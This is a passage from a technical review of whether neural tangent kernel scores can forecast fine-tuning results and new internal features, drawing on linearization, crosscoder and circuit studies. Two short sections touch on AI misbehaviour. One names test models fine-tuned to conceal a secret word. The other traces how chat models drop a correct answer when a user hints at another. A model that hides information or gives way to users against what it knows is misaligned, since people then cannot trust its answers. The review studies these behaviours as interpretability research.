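Shuffling a dataset's labels makes the task impossible but does not change the kernel's eigenvalues, so a score that ignores the labels cannot detect the difference. Image experiments by Wei and colleagues show that this weakness also matters on real tasks.

Besides CIFAR-10 and Food-101, discussed earlier, they compared the kernel with fine-tuning on two other tasks. On CIFAR-100, the kernel's error rate was 19.0% and fine-tuning's was 15.9%. On Flowers-102, the rates were 7.0% and 5.6%. Across all four tasks, the kernel's error rate was between 1.4 and 6.0 points higher. The gaps look larger in relative terms. On CIFAR-10, where the gap was 2.4 points, the kernel made 56% more errors than fine-tuning.

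Their main question was whether one can predict the kernel's own test error from its training data. They found that an old statistical formula, generalized cross-validation, does this well. With ridge λ and N kernel eigenvalues μᵢ, the estimate is

test loss ≈ training loss / (average of λ/(μᵢ + λ))²

The estimate averages the fraction of each eigenvector's pattern that the fit leaves unexplained. If the average is one half, the estimated test loss is four times the training loss. The labels affect the estimate through the training loss.

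Wei and colleagues tested the formula across many combinations of training-set size and ridge. On the four pretrained networks, its correlation with the true test loss was between 0.979 and 0.999. An estimate based only on the eigenvalues had correlations between 0.665 and 0.977, even though the researchers had tuned its two free parameters to fit the results.

Wei and colleagues found that the kernel eigenvalues of a pretrained network fall off more slowly than those of a random one, which on its own should make learning harder. Pretrained kernels still do better because their leading eigenvectors line up with the labels people care about. On CIFAR-100, doubling the training data reduces the test loss by about 1% with the random network's kernel and about 8% with the pretrained one.

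A forecaster can use the formula to draw the kernel's learning curve with little compute and see whether it is flattening. But Wei and colleagues tested it on thousands of images rather than a few dozen texts, so anyone using it on few-shot data should first compare its estimates with a held-out score.

### What linearized image networks get right

In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) kept the images fixed and changed only the labels, which is the kind of comparison that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues lacked. Their results are for networks trained from scratch, but the design would work for fine-tuning too.

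To measure how well a task suits a kernel, they use the same kernel–label alignment as Atanasov and colleagues, but without the normalization. For labels of +1 and −1, it simplifies to

alignment = ‖average of y∇f(x;θ₀)‖²

This is the squared length of the gradient of the average of y times the output. Ordinary backpropagation can compute it without building the kernel matrix, and few label-aware signals available before training take less compute. Because it is not normalized, it can only be used to compare sets of labels for the same model and inputs.

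In the first experiment, they labeled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of one of the kernel's eigenvectors. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues have high alignment by definition, and the linearized networks learned the tasks based on them more easily. The real networks did too, with fewer training steps and smaller weight changes, so the kernel had ranked the tasks correctly.

The kernel was much worse at predicting the level of accuracy than at ranking the tasks. On these tasks the linearized networks did considerably better than the real ones. In a second experiment, where the labels depended on which side of a plane the input fell, the kernel again ranked the tasks correctly for convolutional networks, but the real networks did much better than the linearized ones. Alignment was therefore a good guide to which tasks would be hard, but not to how far the kernel and the network would differ in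 accuracy, or even which would do better.

The gap also depended on the amount of data. When separating five of the CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, some networks did much better than their linearized versions, mostly on larger training sets. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that a network can fit a small dataset without moving far from its starting weights, so the linear approximation stays accurate. This is one reason to expect small gaps in few-shot experiments.

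They also tracked the kernel during training, which bears more directly on the question of internal change. The main change was in the kernel's alignment with the function the network was learning, which grew far more than its alignment with any other function they checked.

This change helped the network fit its training labels quickly, but it didn't always help on new images. In one test, they trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) to predict the 400th eigenvector, then trained two linearized models on the same task, one using the kernel from before training and the other using the kernel from after. The model with the later kernel learned faster but had much lower test accuracy. So a kernel can adapt strongly to a task even when the original kernel predicts better on new images. A forecaster who expected internal change only where fine-tuning beats the kernel would miss cases like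 this.

### Fine-tuning CLIP inside and outside the linear regime

The later *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) studies fine-tuning in three sizes of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. Its eight tasks include recognizing car models, traffic signs, textures and handwritten digits. CLIP's text encoder produces the classifier by encoding a description of each class, and the classifier stays frozen. This setup resembles prompt-based fine-tuning of a language model because neither needs a new, randomly initialized layer.

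They ran two tests that are easy to confuse. The first was the linearization test from the fourteen-task study, which puts the fine-tuned weights into the linearized model. Accuracy fell sharply for all three model sizes, so ordinary fine-tuning had clearly not followed the linearized model. They show the single-task results as plots, but other averages in the paper imply a drop of very roughly 20 points for the smallest model and 10 for the largest.

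The second test was to train the linearized model itself, which amounts to fitting the kernel by gradient descent. Its accuracy was usually very close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, but always somewhat lower. The pretrained gradient features were nearly enough for these tasks, but fine-tuning still left the linear regime. Language models showed the same pattern on AG News with Adam, so it isn't limited to text or to few-shot training sets.

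On CLIP, a good kernel fit would have been a poor predictor of whether the gradient features stayed fixed. The experiments don't address whether any new feature formed.

Both differences shrank as the model grew. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that each weight in a larger model has to change less to fit the data, so training stays closer to the kernel. If the trend continues, kernel forecasts should be more accurate for large models than for the small ones that most studies use. However, three sizes of one model family are weak evidence that it will continue.

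Pretraining mattered a great deal. With the smallest architecture and random starting weights, ordinary training reached an average of 48.5% on the eight tasks and linearized training only 27.8%. With the largest architecture, linearized training did better, at 24.8% against 18.0%, probably because the large network had barely begun to learn in the 2,000 steps allowed. The kind of pretraining also mattered. With an ImageNet classifier that needed a new output layer for each task, linearized training had a real disadvantage in single-task accuracy, much as the kernel does worse on most language tasks without a prompt.

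A practical alternative to forecasting is to train and deploy the linearized model, which rules out changes to the gradient features. This takes about twice the computation and memory to train, and the model takes two to three times as long to run. Weight changes learned separately in this way also combine better. Adding up the changes for all eight tasks gave the smallest CLIP model an average accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 71.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

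### Ranking architectures before training

Kernel-based forecasts have the longest track record in neural architecture search, the search for a good network design among many candidates. Training each candidate takes a lot of compute, so researchers looked for scores they could calculate at the random starting weights. This work is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how such scores tend to fail.

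*Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) uses the kernel's condition number, again without labels, to measure how easily gradient descent can train a network, because a network with a high condition number learns some patterns much more slowly than others. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) reports a Kendall rank correlation of −0.59 between the condition number and accuracy, so in about four out of five pairs of networks, the one with the lower condition number was more accurate. This is useful for narrowing a large pool of candidates, but not for choosing between two good ones.

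In *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel From a Practical Perspective*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2022) asked whether these scores are reliable without any training. They proposed a different score, computed after a small amount of training, that measures how well the gradients line up with the labels. They report that this score then has a meaningful rank correlation with final accuracy, and that with a few epochs of training it can guide existing search methods using much less computation. Their reason for the new score is that modern networks behave nonlinearly. A kernel computed at the starting weights contains no information about how the kernel will change.

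Later results were even less encouraging. Zhou and Zhu, in *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformer*, found that kernel scores that had worked for convolutional networks were ineffective for vision transformers. They argue that the kernel mainly measures how well a network learns smooth patterns, not fine detail. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested predictions from the theory of infinitely wide networks in optimization, uncertainty estimation and continual learning, and found no practical benefit at realistic widths. In one decision-making problem, a method based on the theory did only slightly better than choosing at random.

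Forecasting a fine-tuning run is easier in some ways, because the weights come from pretraining, the kernel comes from the actual network, and the forecaster compares tasks rather than designs. But here too, a score that works for one family of models probably needs to be tested again on the next.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

For large language models, researchers have mostly used the kernel to explain how training changes the model's outputs. They usually recompute it at each step instead of assuming that it stays fixed, so the result is not a forecast from the pretrained weights.

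Ren and Sutherland (2025) apply this approach to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. They describe a "squeezing effect" that can occur when the rejected answers don't come from the model itself. A single-token example shows how it arises. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a training step pushes down the last one. The gradient lowers that token's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains about 10 percentage points, while the two in the middle become less likely even though the training data didn't include them as rejected tokens.

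*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and a reward model scores them. The kernel splits into the same two parts as for a standard classifier, but the first part here is the inner product of the hidden vectors at two positions in the text.

The hidden vectors are quite similar to one another. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and no pair that Tomihari measured had a negative similarity. When no similarity is negative, this inner product means that rewarding an answer raises the logits of its tokens more than those of any other token, whatever the context. The model generated the answer itself, so the answer was probably fairly likely already, and the reward makes the model more confident.

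The experiments with Pythia-2.8B fit this account. During training, the model's predictions for the first token of the answer became steadily less spread out, as measured by entropy. After one epoch, entropy was 1.52 with high-reward data and 2.44 with low-reward data. The answers also became less varied in meaning and style.

Part of the improvement in reward seems to have come from this concentration. When Tomihari drew several answers from each model and kept the best, the reinforcement-trained model's advantage shrank as the number of answers grew. So the earlier model could often produce a good answer already, and reinforcement learning made it do so more reliably. A higher average reward is therefore poor evidence that the model learned a new internal feature.

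One could measure the similarity of the hidden vectors before reinforcement learning begins and use it to predict that confidence will rise and variety will fall. This forecast would be about the model's behavior, so it could come true whether or not new features formed.

Tomihari measured changes in the hidden vectors while testing a variation of the method that first trains only the output layer and then the whole model. This variation gave higher rewards early on, but the hidden vectors moved about as far from their starting values as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The amount of movement didn't account for the difference in reward, and it doesn't show which features, if any, were new.

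## Checking a forecast against what fine-tuning changed

The forecast template names one variable, so checking the forecast means looking for that variable in both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The hardest part is showing that the pretrained model didn't already have it.

### Kernel distance and hidden representations

Kernel distance is the weakest evidence of what fine-tuning changed. As in the toy networks, it can be large when gradients only grow and zero when one of them reverses sign. It also doesn't identify which feature changed.

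Comparing hidden representations is better, because a new internal feature has to change them. The usual method is to run the same N inputs through both models, record the activations at one layer, and compute an N×N table of their inner products for each model. Centered kernel alignment is the cosine similarity between the two tables after centering. The tables are closely related to the tangent kernel, in which each weight matrix's term multiplies the similarity of the incoming activations by the similarity of the gradients at its output, as in the LoRA calculation. Comparing activations leaves out the gradients, so it misses changes in how later layers use an unchanged representation.

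The similarity also detects single features poorly. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and fine-tuning adds one more of the same size. The similarity falls only to √(100/101), or 0.995. If fine-tuning instead triples the activations along one existing direction, the similarity falls to 0.80. Any cutoff between these two values would flag the amplified feature and miss the new one.

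The template uses a linear classifier trained on the activations because it can test for the named variable directly. But a network can carry information without using it, so the classifier shows only that the variable is present.

### Dictionaries trained on both models

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each direction, or "latent", corresponds to one concept. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It computes a single set of strengths fⱼ for each input, then rebuilds each model's activations with that model's own directions:

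base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ(base) and fine-tuned activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ(tuned)

plus a constant for each model. If dⱼ(base) has a length near zero, latent j appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model, so it is tempting to call it a new feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. A standard crosscoder marked 3,176 latents as "chat-only", but most of them were also present in the base model. The training loss penalizes the length of every direction, so it can shrink a weak but real base direction to zero. The base model's version of a concept can also be spread over several other latents. A different loss, which keeps only the most active latents in each batch and has no length penalty, largely avoided both problems.

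To test whether the latents matter, they added the chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, adding every latent removed 78% of the difference. Of the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to chat under the better loss, the top half removed 50% and the bottom half only 6%. Many of these latents were easy to interpret, including one that responds when the user states something false and several that concern different reasons for refusing a request. Over full responses, however, adding every latent removed only 59% of the difference, so a feature could easily be missing from the dictionary.

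Minder and colleagues say they cannot distinguish a latent that chat-tuning created from an existing one that now responds to different inputs, which makes a forecast harder to check. Dictionary size can also skew the results. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes crosscoders whose exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. A toy model with known features reproduced the difference when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. Running a model with crosscoder reconstructions can also change its behavior. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), the reconstructions raised correct tool use by a model trained with reinforcement learning from 19% to an average of 50%.

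The opposite error is common when fine-tuning is narrow, because the changes are so small that a crosscoder uses its limited capacity on features the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations and reserves most of the dictionary for that difference. The paper tests this method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts or trained to conceal a secret word. The method found directions that strengthened or suppressed the trained behavior when added to or subtracted from the activations.

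They also add the same directions to the base model, and every check of a forecast should include this control. If the base model then shows the behavior, its later layers could already use that variable. This doesn't prove that the base model computed the variable from its input, so the check also needs a classifier on the base model's activations.

New text can also cause confusion, since a latent may appear only because nobody ran the base model on the fine-tuning data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a remedy that starts with a dictionary trained on the base model. Training then continues on the base model with the fine-tuning data, next on the fine-tuned model with the old data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Comparing the stages separates the effect of the new text from the effect of the changed weights.

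### A large gain from an old circuit

The most convincing evidence comes from changing a model's internals and observing the effect on its behavior. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. To find one, researchers replace a component's output with its output on a different input and check whether the model's answer changes. Replacing a component's output with that of the same component in another model shows which component accounts for a difference between the models.

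Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used these methods on entity tracking, a task in which the model reads what is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then must complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the components that move information between words. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages.

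| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic improved its entity tracking by 16 points, but the original circuit of 72 heads still accounted for 88% to 89% of the new accuracy. Random sets of heads scored about zero. A new search in the two arithmetic models found larger circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones, tracking the correct object's position and then fetching it. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model.

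A forecaster who predicted a new feature from the 16-point gain would probably have been wrong. The circuit more than doubled in size, but Prakash and colleagues found no new function in it. Their search covered only three kinds of information (the object, the box label and the position), so it could have missed a feature that encodes something else.

### When fine-tuning does build something

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) studied small transformers whose abilities the researchers controlled. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters in a string. Nearly all the counting examples were about the letter a, and in one version only 0.1% were about b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b. They could add a shortcut to the fine-tuning data by making the number of b's always one more than the number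 of a's, so that the model could count a's and add one.

When the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut and the learning rate was small, the model learned to use the shortcut. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and damaged its new skill. A linear classifier could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the small change from fine-tuning a "wrapper" around the old ability.

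The model that had rarely seen b in pretraining did learn to count it when the data contained no reliable shortcut and the learning rate was ten times as large. Something similar happened in a transformer whose weights had been constructed to count only a's. Its attention moved away from its original pattern only when the learning rate was large and the data contained no shortcut. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a new internal feature in the strict sense. Whether it formed depended on the learning rate and on whether the training data happened to contain a shortcut, even though the pretrained model and the intended skill were the same.

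The study also shows why the disappearance of a behavior is poor evidence of internal change. The researchers fine-tuned story-writing models to stop including plot twists. One of them still included a twist in 12% of its stories. After 30 steps of training to include twists again, 56% had one. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining went from 12% to 31% in the same number of steps.

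### Following a circuit through chat training

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied a behavior that people often blame on chat training. A model that knows the right answer to a multiple-choice question may abandon it when the user writes "I think the answer is B." In three models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to the values they had without the user's hint undid 69% to 92% of these switches, while doing the same to random sets of eight heads undid at most 8%.

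These heads already existed after pretraining. Copying the base model's weights for them into the chat model barely changed its behavior, which suggests that the difference does not come from changes chat training made to those weights. The copied heads still receive their inputs from the chat model's other layers, so the difference could lie there. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such hints, was enough to produce the behavior in chat format.

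The measured effect of training depended on the prompt format. When both the base and fine-tuned models were prompted in chat format, training seemed to make four models more likely to switch away from a correct answer. In plain text, which base models can also handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four. Most base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to switch from. Someone who checks a forecast in only one format might therefore report a new feature when the pretrained model couldn't handle the prompt.

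### What counts as the same circuit

How much fine-tuning appears to have changed a model also depends on the size of the parts one compares. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared the 200 most important neurons for three tasks in base and instruction-tuned models. Only 8% to 29% of the neurons were the same, though they were in similar layers. Judging by the neurons, fine-tuning had replaced the circuit, but a comparison of layers would have found little change.

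Circuit size is no better as a sign. The circuits in the arithmetic models more than doubled, but ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved the circuits in *Circuit Condensation* (2026). Counting new connections can also mislead. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports connections that appeared and disappeared during fine-tuning, mostly in the middle layers. It keeps only the connections with the top 5% of scores, so an old connection counts as "added" if it rises into that group. Circuit changes also depend on the training method. At the highest new-task performance in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit than supervised fine-tuning did.

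None of the studies by Prakash, Jain, Minder or Gupta and their colleagues computed the kernel at the pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used the kernel to predict performance but did not examine features. One could still compute the kernel for Llama-7B and see what it would have predicted, but a forecast made after the outcome is known is much weaker evidence. The model was also trained on arithmetic and tested on box questions, so the kernel would have to compare the two kinds of problem, which is a much less familiar use of it.

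### Matching kernel eigenvectors to features

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) comes closest to connecting the kernel with named features. Like the LessWrong post on kernel eigenvectors, it compares each eigenvector's scores with known features. Lin tested the pretrained language model Gemma-3-270M and two small networks that had learned modular addition.

Earlier research found that the small networks represent the two input numbers as waves, then combine these into waves that depend on the sum. In one network, for clock arithmetic with 29 hours, the first 56 eigenvectors of the trained kernel matched the waves for the inputs, and the next 56 matched those for the sum and difference. The match scored 27.5 out of a possible 28 for the first input and 26.5 for the sum, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

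The match with the input waves existed before training because it follows from how the data enters the network. The match with the sum was weak at first and rose fastest around the time the network began to generalize. So the starting kernel contained the features that came with the data, but its leading eigenvectors did not clearly show the feature that training would build, which is the one a forecaster would want to predict.

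For Gemma, Lin used 1,024 short passages from children's stories and 14 grammatical features of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. At each of the 18 layers, Lin computed the 25 leading eigenvectors, picked the best match for each feature on half of the passages, and scored it on the other half. The eigenvectors beat the main directions of variation in the activations on 13 of the 14 features. For nouns, a randomly chosen noun example outscored a randomly chosen non-noun example 99.4% of the time with the eigenvectors and 96.4% of the time with the activation directions. For determiners, such as "the" and "my", the figures were 75.8% and 71.7%.

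This is not yet a method for naming the feature that changed. Lin had a list of candidate features in advance. Without one, someone has to read the highest-scoring passages and guess, which sometimes works (one eigenvector clearly picked out places where an infinitive comes next). Lin also examined Gemma at only one point in its training, not before and after fine-tuning. The evidence is correlational, since no experiment changed the model along an eigenvector to see whether its behavior changed.

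### A fair test

A fair test would use the same runs for the kernel forecasts and the feature checks. Before any training, the forecasters would publish a probability for each run and the rule for checking it. Each task would have eight runs, one for each combination of two prompts, two learning rates and two data sizes. Varying the prompt helps distinguish a missing feature from a bad prompt. Jain and colleagues' results are a good reason to vary the learning rate.

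The people who look for the feature should not see the forecast, the kernel score or the fine-tuned accuracy. They should also receive decoys, such as a model fine-tuned on an unrelated task, to measure how often they find features that aren't there. Suppose they detect 80% of real new features and wrongly report one in 10% of the other cases. If features form in 43% of tasks, about 14% of the reported features will be false. If features form in only 10% of tasks, more than half will be false, so even a perfect forecast would disagree with most of the reported features.

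Pass and fail rules need to be set early, because the first controls often turn out to be flawed. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between two stages of training, which moved 61% to 73% of the difference in behavior. Their rule required an effect more than twice that of the strongest random control. One model failed because some of the random sets of layers included another layer that mattered. They reported the failure and ran new controls that avoided that layer, each of which moved less than 30%. A test of kernel forecasts should report failed rules in the same way.

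The kernel also has to forecast better than simpler methods. The most obvious one uses the pretrained model's accuracy on the new task (its zero-shot accuracy), on the theory that models build new features for tasks they can't yet do. Another is to retrain only the last layer. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, did this with image networks and controlled how closely the new task was related to the old one. Accuracy was higher when the tasks were more closely related, and they suggest that a sharp drop in accuracy from retraining only later layers is a sign of unrelated tasks. But accuracy was well above chance even when the tasks were unrelated, because the networks had kept information they didn't need for the old task.

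*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a more ambitious alternative, a method for predicting the circuit itself. The method fine-tunes the model briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, then extrapolates to estimate which components will matter after full fine-tuning. On four tasks with Mistral-7B, its top 50 components had an overlap of 28% to 36% with those of the fully fine-tuned model. The overlap was 18% to 24% when components were ranked from the pretrained model alone.

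These figures are probably somewhat generous. Chen and colleagues chose the best range for the extrapolation by comparing their estimates with the fully fine-tuned model, which a forecaster couldn't do before fine-tuning. The method also predicts where a change will happen but not what the changed part will represent. Chen and colleagues found that tasks with low initial accuracy needed a much longer extrapolation, which makes zero-shot accuracy a serious alternative predictor.

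### How many tasks it would take

Suppose new features form in 6 of 14 tasks, and the forecast flags 5 of the 6. The hit rate is 83% and the miss rate 17%. With so few tasks, the Wilson interval is a reasonable way to express the uncertainty. For an observed rate p in n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 6, this runs from 44% to 97%. The true hit rate could be excellent or worse than a coin toss.

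The hit rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, since flagging every task would catch all six. If the forecast also flags 3 of the 8 tasks where nothing new formed, the false-alarm rate is 38%, with an interval from 14% to 69%. Flagging eight tasks at random would catch at least five of the six about 12% of the time.

The Brier score is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the feature formed and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the forecast gave 70% to the flagged tasks and 15% to the others, it would score 0.197. Giving every task the overall rate of 43% would score 0.245. If one of the five hits had been a false alarm, the forecast's advantage would have nearly disappeared, with the forecast scoring 0.225 and the overall rate 0.230.

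Narrowing the interval around an 83% hit rate to about ±10 points would take about 53 tasks in which new features form. If they form in 6 of every 14 tasks, that means about 124 tasks in total. The circuit studies suggest that new features may be much rarer. If they form in one task in ten, the total would be about 530.

Repeated runs on the same task add less information than runs on new tasks, because their results tend to be similar. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, eight runs on one task give as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent tasks. The test would then need roughly 70 tasks and 560 runs at the higher rate of feature formation. This is a lot of interpretability work, so a first test should probably use small models and features that a program can label.

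### Results that would refute the forecast

The claim being tested is that a poor kernel fit makes a new feature more likely, beyond what simpler signals already predict. The claim would be refuted most directly if the forecast flagged tasks equally often whether or not a feature formed. With about 53 tasks that form features and 71 that don't, an observed difference of zero in flag rates would have an interval of at most about ±18 percentage points, which would rule out a strong signal but not a weak one.

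The claim would also fail if zero-shot accuracy or last-layer retraining matched or beat the kernel's Brier score on a test of this size, and adding the kernel score to them did not improve the forecast. There would then be no reason to compute the kernel, even if its hit rate were high.

Results within a task could be just as damaging. If a worse prompt turns an unflagged run into a flagged one, but features form equally often with both prompts, then the flag reflects the prompt rather than feature learning. And if checks repeatedly trace large gaps to stronger versions of old circuits, as in entity tracking, then a gap is not good evidence of a new feature, even if it can be predicted accurately.

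A single wrong forecast is very little evidence against the method, because a feature given a 17% chance of forming should still form about one time in six. Among 60 such forecasts, about 10 features should form. If 20 did, the probabilities would be far too low, since 20 or more would form well under 1% of the time if the outcomes were independent and the true rate were 17%.
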